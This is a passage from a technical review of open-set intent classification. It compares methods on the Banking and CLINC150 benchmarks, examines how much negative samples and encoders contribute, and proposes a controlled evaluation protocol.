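EliDecide's lead over the best baseline ranges from almost nothing to 2.4 points. These margins slightly understate its practical advantage, because the best baseline changes across settings and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

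Results for the same baseline can differ by far more than these leads. When Zou and colleagues reran KNNCL, a method that groups similar training examples and flags inputs in sparse regions, it reached a macro-F1 of 77.5% on StackOverflow with 25% of the topics known. The figures in *DROID* imply 37.4% for the same method on the same platform. *DROID* also prints identical results for a plain threshold on StackOverflow and CLINC150 in every setting, presumably by mistake.

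Running every method under one protocol avoids some of these problems. *BOLT* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods for open-set text classification while varying the share of known classes and the share of labelled examples. Most methods overfitted to the training data and performed poorly on unseen classes. The team's own lightweight variants based on language models looked promising against earlier methods. However, three of the four people behind the benchmark also worked on UnLLM, so the benchmark doesn't independently confirm UnLLM's approach.

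### What the negatives contributed

Much of *DROID*'s lead comes from its encoder. The table shows how much two separate changes each improve F1 on Banking, in percentage points, first for the known classes and then for the unknown class.

| Change | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt one encoder to CLINC150, with 500 negatives of each kind | 25.2 / 5.7 | 19.6 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 6.7 |
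| Increase the negatives from 100 to 500 of each kind, with the adapted encoder | 1.7 / 1.4 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.1 / 4.2 |

Adapting the encoder helped more than adding more negatives in every column. The experiment doesn't measure the full contribution of the negatives, because every run used at least ten of each kind. The paper's scores also vary between experiments. With what appears to be the same configuration and 25% of the intents known, F1 on the known Banking classes is 90.8% in this experiment and 85.0% in the main comparison.

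A larger encoder doesn't always improve results. When Zou and colleagues replaced BERT with a fine-tuned Llama 3 and kept their ellipsoids, macro-F1 on Banking fell from 77.8% to 73.8%. On CLINC150, well-chosen spheres without interpolated negatives did almost as well as the ellipsoids with them, which limits how much of the performance can be attributed to the negatives. The remaining gap reflects both the negatives and the more flexible boundary.

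The clearest evidence that negative samples help comes from studies that add them without changing the encoder, so the gains can't be due to a stronger encoder. Xu and colleagues did this with generated text, and Bai and colleagues with noisy feature vectors. Xu and colleagues' gain, however, is the joint effect of the generated text and the loss that uses it.

Even when the encoder is fixed, the rest of the training has to stay the same for a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without negatives and found that adding ordinary mixup lowered its average AUROC on far unknowns from 94.4% to 86.6%. This drop is almost twice as large as the gain from outlier exposure on the same tests.

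### A fairer test

The following design uses public data to compare kinds of negatives, or different methods of training with them:

1. Choose 38 of the 77 Banking intents as known. Reserve ten of the others for development and 29 for the final test, which gives 1,160 near unknowns.
2. Take far unknowns from the eight CLINC150 domains other than banking and credit cards, with two domains for development and six for the final test. Have a person remove requests that match a Banking intent, then draw 1,160 of the rest for the final test.
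3. Before anyone sees the final test, fix one set of 1,000 negatives of each kind. For interpolated negatives, fix the pairs of requests and their mixing weights, so that the vectors can still change as the encoder trains.
4. Give every method the same encoder, known examples and number of training steps. Any further adaptation of the encoder may use only text from the known intents.
5. Allow each method 20 combinations of settings, judged on the development unknowns, and give methods without negatives the same allowance.
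6. Set each threshold to accept 95% of the known validation requests. Report accuracy on the known intents, AUROC and the share of unknown inputs rejected, with near and far unknowns kept separate.
7. Repeat with ten random choices of known intents, using the same choices for every method, and report the differences between methods for each choice.

Researchers could compare kinds of negatives by training one type of classifier on each fixed set, and compare losses or boundaries by giving every method the same set. If a detector rejects 70% of the near unknowns, the margin of error for one choice of intents is about 2.6 points, so a one-point lead on a single choice would be weak evidence of a real difference.

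The team should also search the negatives for close matches to the final test inputs, then report results with and without the matched test inputs. A large difference would mean that much of the gain depends on the kind of overlap that Wang and colleagues found.

A current language model has probably seen the list of Banking intents during training, so when it generates negatives it could reproduce the hidden ones from its training data. Deleting those names and their synonyms would also remove legitimate guesses, so researchers could report results with and without the deletion. A better solution is to replace the hidden intents with requests for new services, written after the generator's training ended.
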